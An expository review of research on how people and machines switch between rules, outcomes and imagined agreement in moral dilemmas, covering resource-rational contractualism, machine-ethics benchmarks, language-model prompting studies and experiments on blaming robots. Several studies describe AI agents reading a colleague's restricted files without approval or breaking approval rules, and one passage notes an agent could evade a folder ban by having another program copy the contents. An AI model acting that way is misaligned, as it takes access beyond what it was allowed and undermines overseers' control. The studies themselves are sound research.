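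Suppose a rule takes 1 unit of effort to use. It produces 10 units of benefit in ordinary cases but only 5 in unusual ones, which nobody had in mind when they made the rule. Imagined bargaining takes 4 units of effort and produces 10 units of benefit in ordinary cases and 20 in unusual ones.

| | Rule | Imagined bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Unusual case | 5 − 1 = 4 | 20 − 4 = 16 |

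If *q* is the share of cases that are unusual, the rule is worth 9 − 5*q* on average and bargaining is worth 6 + 10*q*. These are equal when *q* is 0.2, so someone who must use one method for every case should bargain if more than one case in five is unusual.

If all the benefits were ten times as large and the costs stayed the same, the rule would be worth 99 − 50*q* and bargaining 96 + 100*q*. Bargaining would then be worth more than the rule if more than one case in fifty was unusual. This is why the theory predicts that people will put in more effort when the stakes are high.

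A person who can tell ordinary cases from unusual ones can do better still. If one case in five is unusual, either method alone is worth 8 on average, while following the rule in ordinary cases and bargaining in unusual ones is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 16 = 10.4. Finding out which kind of case this is therefore improves the average result if the effort involved reduces the value by less than 2.4 per case. A sense that something is odd may be enough, and it takes very little effort.

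One problem with the formula as a measure of harm is that subtracting a cost from the product of people's gains makes the result depend on the unit of measurement. Without the cost, changing the unit doesn't affect which arrangement has the largest product. If two people each gain $3,000, the product is 9 million when gains are measured in dollars and 9 when they are measured in thousands of dollars. That change of unit divides the product by a million but the cost by only a thousand, so the theory needs a further rule for comparing them.

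Multiplication also fails when people lose, because two people who each lose 3 have the same product, 9, as two people who each gain 3. The usual solution is to exclude any arrangement that leaves someone worse off than they would be with no deal. But in a harm dilemma, someone often has to end up worse off. If the doctor treats the sixth patient first, the first patient waits longer and gets nothing in return, so the two of them would have no deal that meets this condition.

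They could still agree on a policy. Someone who is first in line with a sore throat today may be sixth with a heart attack next year, so nearly everyone can expect to benefit if doctors treat the sickest patients first. The theory can account for triage, but only if the imagined bargain covers many cases. The answer can depend on whether people imagine a deal about this case or about a policy, and the formula doesn't specify which they should imagine.

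#### Do people switch when more is at stake?

In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues tested the prediction about stakes with 200 online participants. Half read about a doctor with ten patients in line, the first of whom was never the sickest. The patients' symptoms ranged from mild to moderate in one version and from moderate to severe in the other. The other participants read that a stranger had offered a man named Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue. All participants rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to follow the rule and how acceptable to break it.

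| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient first | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Paint the doors | 4.4 | 5.3 |

All four differences were in the predicted direction and statistically significant, though the difference for turning the stranger away was only narrowly significant (*p* = 0.04). The effect was largest in the medical story, which is useful because much of the other evidence about bargaining concerns property. When the symptoms were severe, participants thought breaking the rule was better than following it. With $5 million on offer, they still rated turning the stranger away higher on average.

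Someone who always weighed the rule against the outcome could give the same answers. A larger offer gives Hank and his neighbours more to share, so it should weigh more heavily against a fixed respect for property. The medical story is a slightly better test, because Wu and colleagues kept the same gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest one. But a gap between moderate and severe symptoms may matter more than an equal gap between mild and moderate ones, especially if the sickest patient could die.

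Trujillo and colleagues provide better evidence than a change in average ratings. A third of their participants switched methods, and they did so in the predicted direction, bargaining when the stakes were high. A model in which people did the reverse did not fit the data. But the theory's central prediction described only a minority of participants.

The footbridge case also fits the theory poorly. Six lives are at stake and the situation is extremely unusual, so under the theory people should think hard about it instead of relying on a rule. Most people still refuse to push. Imagined bargaining gives the same answer for the push and the switch, so a rule about how people may treat a victim seems to influence their judgment even when the stakes are very high.

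#### What the commentators said

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that published the theory, also published 27 commentaries on it in June 2026. In *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, Kardos doubts that the methods form a neat hierarchy, with quick rules at the bottom and full negotiation at the top. He argues that mental capacity alone doesn't determine which method people use. He points to inconsistencies between decisions, people's preferences among ways of judging, and the lasting influence of stored rules and habits.

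Ng and colleagues' experiments support his doubt. Participants followed norms more when they had to think of reasons for their answers, although the theory suggests that people who think harder will rely on rules less. Levine and colleagues can reply that capacity was never the only factor, since they also expect people to reopen a question when they think they would personally gain from a new deal, as when a junior employee objects to allocating offices by seniority. But they would find it harder to explain a preference for rules that has nothing to do with effort or gain.

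Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, object that the theory neglects real procedures. Research on justice has found that when a process is fair, people often accept an outcome they would otherwise reject. A patient may accept a long wait if the nurse listened to him and applied the same criteria to everyone. The wait is no shorter than if the nurse had ignored him, so a theory based only on what each person gains from the final arrangement can't explain why he minds it less.

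They also think people are bad at imagining bargains. Negotiators overestimate how strong their own arguments are, how fair their demands are, and how much the other side will agree with them. Some of these errors persist even through a real negotiation. If, in the worked example, they cut the benefit of imagined bargaining in unusual cases from 20 to 8, bargaining would have a net benefit of 4 in those cases, the same as the rule, and it would still be worse in ordinary cases. A person who knew she made these errors would do best to keep to the rule.

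Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that the theory fails to distinguish self-interested bargaining, as in Gauthier's contractualism, from justification to others, as in Scanlon's. The difference matters most when one side is much stronger. Levine and colleagues acknowledge the problem themselves, giving the example of a worker who accepts terrible pay and conditions because he has no better option. The deal benefits both sides, but many people still think it is wrong.

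Levine and colleagues list other judgments that the theory does not cover. Some people condemn acts that have no victim, and nearly everyone thinks that parents owe a great deal to a newborn baby, who has no bargaining power. Lloyd adds judgments about animals and future generations. These exceptions are important for harm dilemmas, which often involve people who can't bargain, such as the newborns who need the same intensive care bed.

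In their commentary, *Delegation to legitimate authority as a resource rational mechanism*, Radkani and Saxe extend the theory, suggesting that people also save effort by letting a legitimate representative decide. The doctor at the clinic might follow the hospital's triage committee without working out what the patients would agree to or why the committee chose its criteria. This would bring real procedures back into the theory, since people presumably judge an authority's legitimacy partly by how it was appointed and how it decides.

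*What is Morality for?*, by Lieder, Cheung and Maier, raises a more basic problem, which is that other moral theories can also be combined with the idea that people's mental resources are limited. A consequentialist could fill in the same table with methods for finding the greatest total welfare, and would also predict that people use rules in routine cases and think harder when the stakes are high. Evidence that people save mental effort therefore doesn't show that they are trying to approximate agreement.

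Levine and colleagues replied to the commentaries in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026). They use them to revise the theory and clarify its limits, and group their replies into possible extensions, challenges and wider applications.

#### Could any result refute the theory?

The broad version of the theory is very hard to refute. Its defenders can count both a yes and a no as bargaining. They can also say that someone who kept to a rule found bargaining not worthwhile, or that a judgment falls outside the theory's scope. Nobody has independently measured the costs and benefits in the formula, so a researcher can choose values afterwards to fit almost any result.

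However, some of the theory's specific predictions could be shown to be false. If people relied more on rules as cases became more unusual and more serious, across many kinds of case, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Trujillo and colleagues could have found this pattern but did not.

A stricter experiment would fix the numbers in advance. Participants could learn a rule for dividing rewards and a slower method of finding out what the other players want. The researchers would measure how long each method took and pay participants for good decisions, then vary how often the rule gave poor results. The theory would predict roughly when people should switch methods, which in the worked example is when the rule gives poor results in one case in five. Switching at a very different point, or never switching, would count against the claim that people choose methods efficiently.

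Even a success in that experiment would not answer Lieder and colleagues' objection. To answer it, researchers would need cases in which the arrangement people would agree to differs from the one with the greatest total benefit. In a simple example from Levine and colleagues, two people have to divide ten tokens, which are worth $1 each to one person and $2 each to the other. Giving all the tokens to the second person produces the most money, $20, but the first person would never agree to it. An even split produces only $15 but benefits them both. When people make exceptions to rules in cases like this, the exceptions they make would show whether they are seeking an arrangement everyone would agree to or the greatest total benefit.

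The theory also predicts that people can reason backwards from rules to the reasons for them. Levine and colleagues imagine a traveller who reaches a village where anyone may take as much water as they like from the nearby well, but only one bucket a week from a distant well unless they are sick or pregnant. The traveller can guess that water from the distant well is scarcer and cleaner. People who make such guesses should also be better at spotting sensible exceptions, such as one for an infant. Levine and colleagues say this still needs testing. A consequentialist could explain the same guesses, so this test would mainly show whether people understand rules as solutions to a problem.

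### Different people, different methods

The first three accounts describe how one person reasons. But a group can appear to combine methods when few of its members do. Suppose 30 people always follow a rule, 30 always bargain, and 30 switch to bargaining when the stakes are high. A third of the group will approve of breaking the rule at low stakes and two thirds at high stakes. Ninety people who all weighed the same considerations, with some randomness in their answers, could produce the same averages.

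Researchers have to question each person repeatedly to tell these groups apart. In the first group, 60 of the 90 people would never change their answers. Similarly, in the fishing hook case, nearly three quarters of participants gave the same answer however many people were interested. The 59.7% who rejected every kind of damage to Hank's neighbour's property each saw only one offer, so we can't tell whether a different offer would have changed their answers.

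The differences between people seem fairly lasting, judging by the repeated CNI tests. Bartels found that people who agreed more strongly with rules against harm, and people who relied more on intuition, judged his dilemmas differently from others. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar also argue that models of agreement should account for individual differences.

The same person may reason differently in different situations, following a strict rule about property but choosing whatever saves the most lives in a hospital. Studies that sort people into groups have usually used a single kind of story, so they don't show that people come in three types. Researchers would need to give the same people dilemmas about property, queues, injury and death to find out whether a person who bargains in one also bargains in the others.

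### How comparing cases changes the answer

Bartels showed that people's judgments depend on how a researcher presents the options, which wouldn't happen if people used fixed weights or a fixed method. In his first study, judgments varied with whether a dilemma drew attention to a moral rule or to the consequences. In his studies of damage to natural resources, people who saw one policy at a time were influenced by how strongly they endorsed moral rules and by how they tended to think. In the side-by-side comparison mentioned earlier, the total damage decided people's judgments instead.

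One likely reason is that amounts are hard to judge on their own. A participant who reads that a policy will destroy some of a river's fish may not know whether that is a lot, but she can easily tell that a rule against causing harm applies. When a second policy would destroy twice as many, she can easily see that it is worse. Under resource-rational contractualism, the comparison matters because it makes outcome-based reasoning take less mental effort, while under an account based on weights, it matters because it makes outcomes more noticeable. The finding fits both explanations, so it shows that the mix of reasoning can change but not which account is right.

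Comparing cases doesn't always lead people to judge by outcomes. When Barak-Corren and colleagues presented the switch and the footbridge together, participants tended to give both the same answer. Some approved of acting in both, as a utilitarian would. Others rejected acting in both, which fits a rule against causing death by acting. This second group fits the coherence account better than the view that comparison simply makes people count lives. On the coherence account, people feel pressure to treat two cases with the same numbers of deaths alike, and they can do so by changing either answer.

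In a second experiment, Barak-Corren and colleagues removed the option of doing nothing, so participants had to choose between two harmful acts. They preferred the one that would save more lives, even though it was more upsetting to carry out. Similarly, Lopez and colleagues found that people who had to break some of their promises thought it best to break as few as possible. When every option breaks the rule, people can't use the rule to choose between them, but they can choose by the number of lives saved.

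A bystander at a railway line has to judge a single case with no time to compare it with others, whereas a hospital committee writing a triage policy can consider dozens of cases together. The same people might therefore give more weight to a prohibition when deciding about one patient than when writing a policy, and neither judgment is obviously the one that reflects what they really think.

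## Building the three kinds of reasoning into artificial agents

The designer of an artificial agent, like a committee writing a triage policy, has to decide how to handle many cases before any of them comes up. The field of *machine ethics* tries to build ethical considerations into machines. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 49 papers describing 48 such systems. Some researchers would not let a machine act on its own where people disagree about what is right. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that not acting is a moral choice too. Keeping driverless cars off the road, for example, would mean accepting accidents that the cars could have prevented.

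### What each kind of reasoning requires

Suppose a computer controls the sluice gate in the flooding valley, with five campers in the main channel and one in the side channel.

To use rules, the computer needs a list of norms, a way to recognise when an act breaks one, and an order of priority for when norms conflict. "Never open the gate during a flood" is easy to check because it depends only on the gate and the water level. "Do not kill" is much harder to check because the computer has to detect the person in the side channel and predict that the water will reach him. Even a simple rule about harm can therefore require a model of outcomes.

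To use outcomes, the computer needs to predict what each available act would lead to, how likely each result is, and how good or bad it would be. The designer has to supply the values, including whose welfare counts and by how much, and choose an attitude to risk. Suppose opening the gate halfway has an 80% chance of a result worth 4 and a 20% chance of one worth −2, while leaving it shut is certain to give a result worth 2. A computer that maximises the average will open the gate halfway, which averages 2.8. One that avoids the worst possible result will leave it shut. As Stenseke (2023) points out in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, the two methods take about the same computing time but can differ a great deal morally.

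To use an imagined agreement, the computer needs a model of who is affected, what they want, and what will happen to each of them if they don't agree. The designer also has to specify the procedure, because the campers' answer depends on when they bargain.

Levine and colleagues' proposal for AI systems has versions that need different amounts of information. In the most detailed one, the agent models each person's particular values and simulates a negotiation between them. A less demanding version fills in missing details with reasonable guesses. The agent could instead use agreed welfare weights, with equal weights as a possible default. Sometimes it should stop simulating and ask the real people, so it needs to recognise those cases and know what to ask.

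### How much computing moral principles take

A machine often has to judge a whole plan instead of one act. Lindner and colleagues (2020) analysed how hard it is for a computer to decide whether a plan is permissible under different moral principles.

*Duties* are the easiest to build in. If the designer has already labelled each kind of act as permitted or forbidden, a program can check each step of a plan once. This takes *linear time*, so a plan with twice as many steps takes about twice as long to check.

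*Utilitarianism* is much harder. To approve a plan, the program has to establish that nothing else the agent could do would lead to a better result. This problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory no greater than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes.

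Checking whether a plan obeys a principle against causing harm is co-NP-complete. Co-NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly confirm a "no" when given the right evidence. Suppose a robot carries out a 30-step plan and a cellar floods. Leaving out one step may not have prevented the flood, because another step would have caused it anyway. If someone identifies a combination of steps that the robot could have left out to keep the cellar dry, a program can quickly confirm that the plan caused the flood. But to clear the plan, the program may have to rule out every combination of steps, and a 30-step plan has more than a billion.

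Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every PSPACE-complete or co-NP-complete problem in a reasonable time. The difficulty remains even with perfect prediction. In a similar analysis, Stenseke imagines a machine that can instantly look up the value of any plan. With four possible acts, each of which it can do only once, it has 15 combinations to compare, or 64 plans if the order matters. With ten acts, the same formulas give 1,023 combinations and 9,864,100 plans.

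These results describe the worst case. A machine with four options can compare all 64 plans, and one with many more options can often find a good plan without proving that it is the best. The result for duties also assumes that someone has already labelled the acts, which is difficult. Stenseke rejects the general claim that following rules takes less computation than judging by outcomes. Legal rules seem simple partly because courts interpret them and the police enforce them. An agent that works out which rules everybody could accept, or what people would agree to, has to consider how others would respond, which can be as hard as finding the best outcome.

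### Combining duties with outcomes

Designers can reduce these demands by using rules to narrow the options before the agent compares outcomes. According to Stenseke, most systems that combine the two theories use rules in similarly limited ways, such as to block certain acts, save time, or provide a default when the agent has no other basis for choosing.

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) tested several combinations in a simulated search and rescue. A rescue vehicle moves around a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims, each of whom it must reach within 45 units of time. A user assigns it one victim, but it can carry two. A norm forbids entering the grid's five hazard zones. The researchers ran five agents on the same 1,000 random maps under two conditions. Entering a hazard cell always broke the norm, but it took extra time in only one condition, where it required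 six units instead of one.

| Agent | Behaviour | Assigned victim rescued when hazards cost no extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Heads straight for the assigned victim | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Also picks up nearby victims | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Heads for the assigned victim but avoids hazard zones | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Picks up nearby victims and avoids hazard zones | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | As above, but only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time | 81.1% |

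When hazards slowed the vehicle down, the utilitarian-deontic agent broke no norms and rescued more victims than either the utilitarian or the deontic agent. This seems to favour combining duties with outcomes, although in this condition obeying the norm also kept the vehicle out of cells that slowed it down. The amoral agent aimed only to reach its assigned victim, yet it rescued that victim in only 72.6% of runs, compared with 81.3% for the deontic agent.

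The condition without the delay is a better test of how much the norm hinders rescue. In that condition, the amoral agent always rescued its assigned victim, while the deontic agent failed nearly one time in five. A designer would have to decide whether keeping out of hazard zones justifies losing that many lives.

The utilitarian-deontic agent's main weakness was that it often abandoned the assigned victim, partly because of how it calculated utility. It added 100 points for each victim delivered to safety and 50 for each on board, and it subtracted 100 for each death, as well as points for time and exposure to hazards. Suppose it is on its way to John, its assigned victim, when it detects Sheila four cells away. Picking her up adds 50 points and subtracts 4, so it turns aside. The calculation stops when it picks her up, so if John dies ten units later because of the detour, his death isn't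 counted. An agent that calculated to the end of the mission would have counted it, so the problem is that the prediction stopped too early, not that the agent judged by outcomes.

The dutiful agent corrected the fault by keeping a commitment. It turned aside only if it could still reach John in time, and for at most one extra victim per mission. Without the hazard delay, it rescued an average of 1.540 victims and also broke no norms. The utilitarian-deontic agent, whose calculation stopped too early, rescued an average of 1.361.

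In this simulation, people die when help comes too late, and the vehicle never injures anyone. So the results concern whom to rescue and which risks to take, and they can't show how an agent should treat a ban on killing.

### Ranking norms in order

The vehicle had one norm about hazards, but many harm dilemmas involve several conflicting norms. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lets designers arrange norms in a strict order. It then scores agents on 98 scenarios that resemble trolley cases, in which a simulated robot can pull levers or push people, animals and other robots.

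For each norm, an agent gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it complies. The overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and the weight of every other norm is:

(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

Here β is the smallest difference in compliance that the designer considers significant. If β is 0.01 and there are two norms, the higher one has a weight of (1 + 1)/0.01 = 200. A third norm above them would have a weight of (201 + 1)/0.01 = 20,200. An improvement of 0.01 on a higher norm therefore counts for more than perfect compliance with everything below it.

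In one scenario, a trolley is heading towards five people. The robot can divert it onto a track with three people, or push a single bystander in front of it. One norm forbids harming someone personally, by pushing them. Another calls for as few deaths as possible, and an act's compliance with it is 1 minus the number of deaths divided by five. The overall scores depend on which norm comes first:

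| Act | Deaths | "No personal harm" first | "Fewest deaths" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The scores rank the acts correctly for each order of norms, but a small gap in score can reflect an important difference between acts. When avoiding personal harm comes first, doing nothing scores only 0.002 less than pulling the lever, although two more people die. A researcher who sees only a score of 0.995 could easily think the robot had done almost everything right.

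If the norm against pushing comes first in a strict order, the system also forbids a push no matter how many lives it would save, although most people would make an exception to save a billion. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, which is that a strict order can't represent dilemmas where two norms are equally strong.

#### What the agents learned

Rosen and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Each agent earned 100 points for reaching its goal, lost 100 if it came to harm, and lost 1 for every step it took. The agents differed in how their training treated violations of norms:

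- *Reward only*: a standard learning method called PPO, with no penalty for violations.
- *Shaped reward*: the same method, with a cost for violations subtracted from the reward.
- *PPO-Lagrangian* and *CPO*: two methods from research on safe reinforcement learning, which seek the highest reward while keeping the cost of violations below a limit.

The main results cover 14 combinations of a scenario and an order of norms. The shaped-reward agent did best in all 14, with scores from 0.786 to 0.996. CPO scored between 0.470 and 0.906. PPO-Lagrangian did worse than a randomly acting agent in 13 combinations, and the reward-only agent did so in 12.

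The reward-only agent's failure is unsurprising, since its reward didn't depend on the people on the tracks. PPO-Lagrangian's results are more worrying because its training did penalize violations. Giving an agent the right norms is not enough if the learning method doesn't make it follow them.

The random agent also shows why a high score isn't evidence of moral reasoning. In a scenario that allows pushing, pulling a lever or self-sacrifice, it scored 0.955 when avoiding personal harm was ranked first, probably because an agent that moves at random rarely pushes anyone. Even the trained agents didn't have to work out which norms mattered, because the designers had already ranked them.

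### Asking language models to imagine an agreement

Designers can tell a language model how to reason in ordinary words. Levine and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, all from 2025 or earlier. The models had to give yes-or-no answers in 120 easy and 120 hard cases about an AI agent that could break a rule when the person the rule protects could not be contacted.

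In one hard case, an AI research assistant needs a single figure from an absent colleague's file. The figure is essential to a grant application worth $1 million to the research group. The colleague, Dr. Chen, keeps the file in a restricted folder, but a mistake in the settings lets the assistant read it. In the matching easy case, the figure would save someone about 15 minutes. The folder contains confidential genetic data, and Dr. Chen could lose his licence to do genetic research at the institution if the assistant opens it.

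The researchers used four kinds of prompt:

- *Minimal*: give only a yes or a no.
- *Rules*: identify the most obvious rules and apply them.
- *Bargaining*: simulate a negotiation between everyone affected, and treat the result as the moral answer.
- *Choice of method*: bargain if the situation is unusual and the stakes are at least moderate, and otherwise apply a rule.

Levine and colleagues measured effort by the number of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model produces. With every prompt, the models answered nearly all the easy cases correctly. With the rules prompt, they used few tokens but got many hard cases wrong. With the bargaining prompt, they were nearly perfectly accurate in both kinds of case but used the most tokens, even when a rule would have been enough. The choice-of-method prompt produced results in between, with the models usually applying a rule in easy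 cases and bargaining more often in hard ones. This prompt helped o4-mini most. With the minimal prompt, the models used the fewest tokens and were reasonably accurate, though less so in hard cases.

These accuracy figures depend on who decided what was correct. Levine and colleagues developed the cases, with Gemini 2.5 Flash drafting the stories under their direction, and they also set the correct answers. An answer was correct if it matched what would benefit everyone involved, which favours agreement by construction:

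| | Hard cases | Easy cases |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from breaking the rule | Small | Large |
| Benefit from breaking the rule | Large and shared | Small and one-sided |
| Answer from following the rule | Don't break it | Don't break it |
| Answer the researchers counted as correct | Break it | Don't break it |
| Answer from weighing total harm and benefit | Break it | Don't break it |

A model that always followed the rule would get exactly half the answers right, however carefully it reasoned. The bargaining prompt also had models use nearly the same method the researchers had used to set the answers, so their near-perfect accuracy with it shows that they can follow instructions to look for mutual benefit, but it doesn't show that the answers are morally right.

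The last row of the table shows that adding up harms and benefits would give the same answers as bargaining, but the researchers didn't test a prompt that told models to do this. As in experiments with people, a better test would include cases where the two methods disagree, such as one where breaking a rule would benefit a thousand people but leave the absent colleague clearly worse off.

The experiment provides evidence that a simple prompt can make a model spend more effort on unusual cases, but the harms involved were mostly to privacy, work and property, and no lives were at stake.

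### When a rule prevents an agent from helping

In 2022, Jin and colleagues asked language models to predict when people would accept breaking a familiar rule, such as the one against cutting in line. Leading a model through questions based on moral psychology made its predictions more accurate. The test did not examine how models choose their own actions.

In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied what models choose when following a rule would let someone come to harm. He used 264 scenarios in which an agent needs approval before it may act, but waiting would cause a loss to an absent third party. The agent can follow the rule and let the loss happen, openly break the rule to prevent the loss without gaining anything itself, or contact the person who gives approval, which respects the rule but comes too late to help.

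The study compared three fairly small models: Ai2's OLMo-3, Meta's Llama-3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Before choosing, OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 either reasoned about what was at stake or used the same number of tokens to restate the situation. Reasoning made OLMo-3 7.6 percentage points less likely to break the rule and 12.3 points more likely to follow it and let the loss happen. Llama-3.1 also became 5 points less likely to break the rule, but it became more likely to contact the approver instead.

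The test of GPT-OSS-20B compared its choices without any reasoning with its choices after its usual reasoning. In the 258 scenarios with a clear answer both times, its choices were:

| Choice | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule and let the loss happen | 27 (10%) | 84 (33%) |
| Contact the approver too late | 91 (35%) | 109 (42%) |
| Break the rule and prevent the loss | 140 (54%) | 65 (25%) |

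In 44 scenarios, the model switched directly between breaking the rule and letting the loss happen. In 42 of them, it switched to following the rule.

Reasoning had seemed helpful in a separate set of scenarios, where the rule usually also prevented harm. Under pressure, OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 sometimes chose an act that they had labelled wrong when asked about somebody else, and reasoning about the stakes made this less common. The scenarios about approval suggest that, at least for OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning moved choices towards the stated rule whether or not it protected anyone. Reasoning reduced Llama-3.1's rule-breaking much less than in the other scenarios, which may mean that the model also took the third party's loss into account. However, the two sets of scenarios also differed in other ways.

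A designer might still want an agent to wait for approval. Approval rules exist partly because an agent can be wrong about an emergency, and in these scenarios it was always right. The scenarios also all had the same structure, and two language models wrote them. Reblitz-Richardson, the only human reviewer, checked ten scenarios and chose to break the rule in nine. A follow-up study could vary how certain the loss is and test whether models become more willing to break the rule as it becomes more certain.

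This finding resembles Ng and colleagues' result that people followed norms slightly more when they had to think of reasons. But when Levine and colleagues told models to imagine a negotiation, more reasoning led the models to break rules. The studies used different models and cases, so they aren't directly comparable. Together, they suggest that more reasoning doesn't reliably lead to either following rules or making exceptions, and that what a designer tells a model to reason about matters at least as much as how long it reasons.

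### Where each kind of reasoning fails

A list of rules can leave out dangerous acts. In the rules prompt for their experiment, Levine and colleagues told models to permit an act if no rule applied to it. Under that instruction, an agent forbidden to open restricted folders would be allowed to ask another program to copy their contents, if no rule covered such requests. A designer could instead forbid everything the rules don't mention, but then the agent couldn't act in an unforeseen emergency.

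Rules can also cover the wrong cases, like the park sign that seems to ban ambulances but not drones. An agent that understood the sign's purpose could correct both mistakes, but it would then rely on its own predictions about outcomes or about what people would agree to.

Those predictions become less reliable as plans get longer. If an agent predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all 20 steps of a plan right only 36% of the time. Searching through more plans can make this worse, because the plan with the highest predicted value is often one whose value the agent has overestimated. In a harm dilemma, the agent could therefore cause a definite injury now for a rescue that never happens.

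An agent that relies on imagined agreement also risks being wrong about what people want. In one of Levine and colleagues' cases, an AI project assistant needs an old email from the private archive of Chloe, a colleague who is away. DeepSeek R1 simulated a negotiation and concluded that she would probably consent, since the email would help to secure her bonus and her job. This is plausible because the story specifies that the email is about work and isn't sensitive, and that Chloe wants the project to succeed. An agent in a real office would have to guess these details. Chloe might care more about her privacy than her bonus, or her archive might contain messages about an illness.

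If an agent acts on 1,000 guesses that someone would consent, and 95% of them are correct, it will wrongly assume consent from 50 people. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistake in many offices at once. And the agent usually works for someone who benefits from a "yes", so like Hank with his absent neighbour, it may be too quick to assume one.

A machine can sometimes avoid guessing whether people agree by making it easier to get their actual agreement. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m., where all the affected neighbours have agreed to a late New Year's Eve party. A police officer who doesn't know about the agreement would reasonably stop the party, while an AI system that had a record of it could recommend an exception. When an agent can't reach people in time, its designers can still test how well it predicts their answers, using cases where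 someone can ask them afterwards. If it often predicts that people will agree when they don't, it should not act on consent it has only predicted.

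## What people want from machines, and whether designers should follow it

An artificial agent can use rules, outcomes and imagined agreement, but somebody has to decide how much weight each gets. Designers could copy the mix that ordinary people use, though people may not want a machine to decide as a person would. To find out, psychologists have repeated the trolley experiments with robots in place of human bystanders, using stories that almost all involve deaths.

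### A robot at the switch

In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues compared how people judge humans and robots in two online experiments with 316 participants between them. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) used a slightly improved version of their story. In the story, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and steering and will crash into a wall. Switching it onto a side rail would save the four but kill a miner working there. The only one who can reach the switch is either "a repairman" or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot".

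Participants first make what Komatsu and colleagues call a *norm judgment*, saying whether switching the train is permissible. They then read what the agent did and make a *blame judgment*, saying how much blame it deserves. When people assign blame, they consider the agent's reasons and whether it could have done otherwise, as well as the norm. They can therefore hold two agents to the same norm and still blame one more for breaking it.

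Malle's group found that participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice the single miner, and blamed the robot more than the human for letting the four die. Participants generally thought the human was allowed to make the sacrifice, but they blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

The difference in norms has not held up well. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reports that thirteen later studies by Malle's group found similar norms for humans and robots in dilemmas like this one. In *Should Robots Kill?*, Hristova and Grinberg told 159 people about a runaway trolley that would kill five workers in a metal plant. The agent was a man, a humanoid robot that thinks and feels as humans do, or an automated management system. The agent could stop the trolley by dropping a worker in front of it in one version, and by dropping a heavy container with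 a worker standing on top in the other.

| Agent | Should drop the worker | Should drop the container |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 57% | 81% |
| Humanoid robot | 73% | 84% |
| Automated system | 73% | 86% |

Participants were clearly more willing to accept a death as a side effect than as a means (84% against 66% overall), but the type of agent made no statistically significant difference. With about 27 people in each of the six groups, the 16-point gap in the first column could easily be due to chance. However, Chen and Xie cite an experiment by Chu and Liu (2023) that also found a gap when the rescue required using the victim as a means, where more people thought a robot should go ahead than thought a human should. If the gap is real, people may be relaxing one rule for machines, the rule against using somebody as a means.

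Other results are mixed. Hristova and Grinberg's participants rated the sacrifice as more permissible for the two artificial agents than for the human. But PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment in which participants judged an AI's action in the trolley dilemma less permissible and more blameworthy than a human's. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), cites an earlier study by Komatsu in which neither the type of agent nor its action affected judgments of wrongness.

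*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) summarizes a set of more than 80 experiments. The researchers who ran them concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. Judging machines by outcomes is different from wanting them to be utilitarian. Someone who doubts that a machine has intentions can only judge it by its results, whatever she wants it to aim at. Chen and Xie report that Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo found that when people credit a machine with more ability to plan and act, they judge it more as they would judge a human, with attention to intentions.

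### Blame for doing nothing

The difference in blame has replicated better. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016) found it again in three studies reported in *Which robot am I thinking about?* Participants blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, and did the opposite for humans.

Komatsu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Japan. They had the story translated into Japanese and back into English to check the wording, and analysed answers from 503 Japanese participants. A second experiment compared Japan and the United States. Participants in the two countries differed somewhat in what they thought a robot should do, but both groups blamed a robot more for failing to intervene. Some people refused to judge the robot at all, for instance because it was "just a robot" or because its designers were responsible. In the first Japanese experiment, 39 of the 240 people who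 read about the robot refused (16%), compared with an average of 32% in three earlier American studies.

Robots that only give advice face a similar penalty. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr and colleagues (2021) found that people gave a robot that recommended doing nothing an average blame rating of 5.3, compared with 3.4 for a human who gave the same advice. The data were about 70 times more likely if the type of adviser affected blame than if it didn't. The evidence was inconclusive for advisers who recommended acting.

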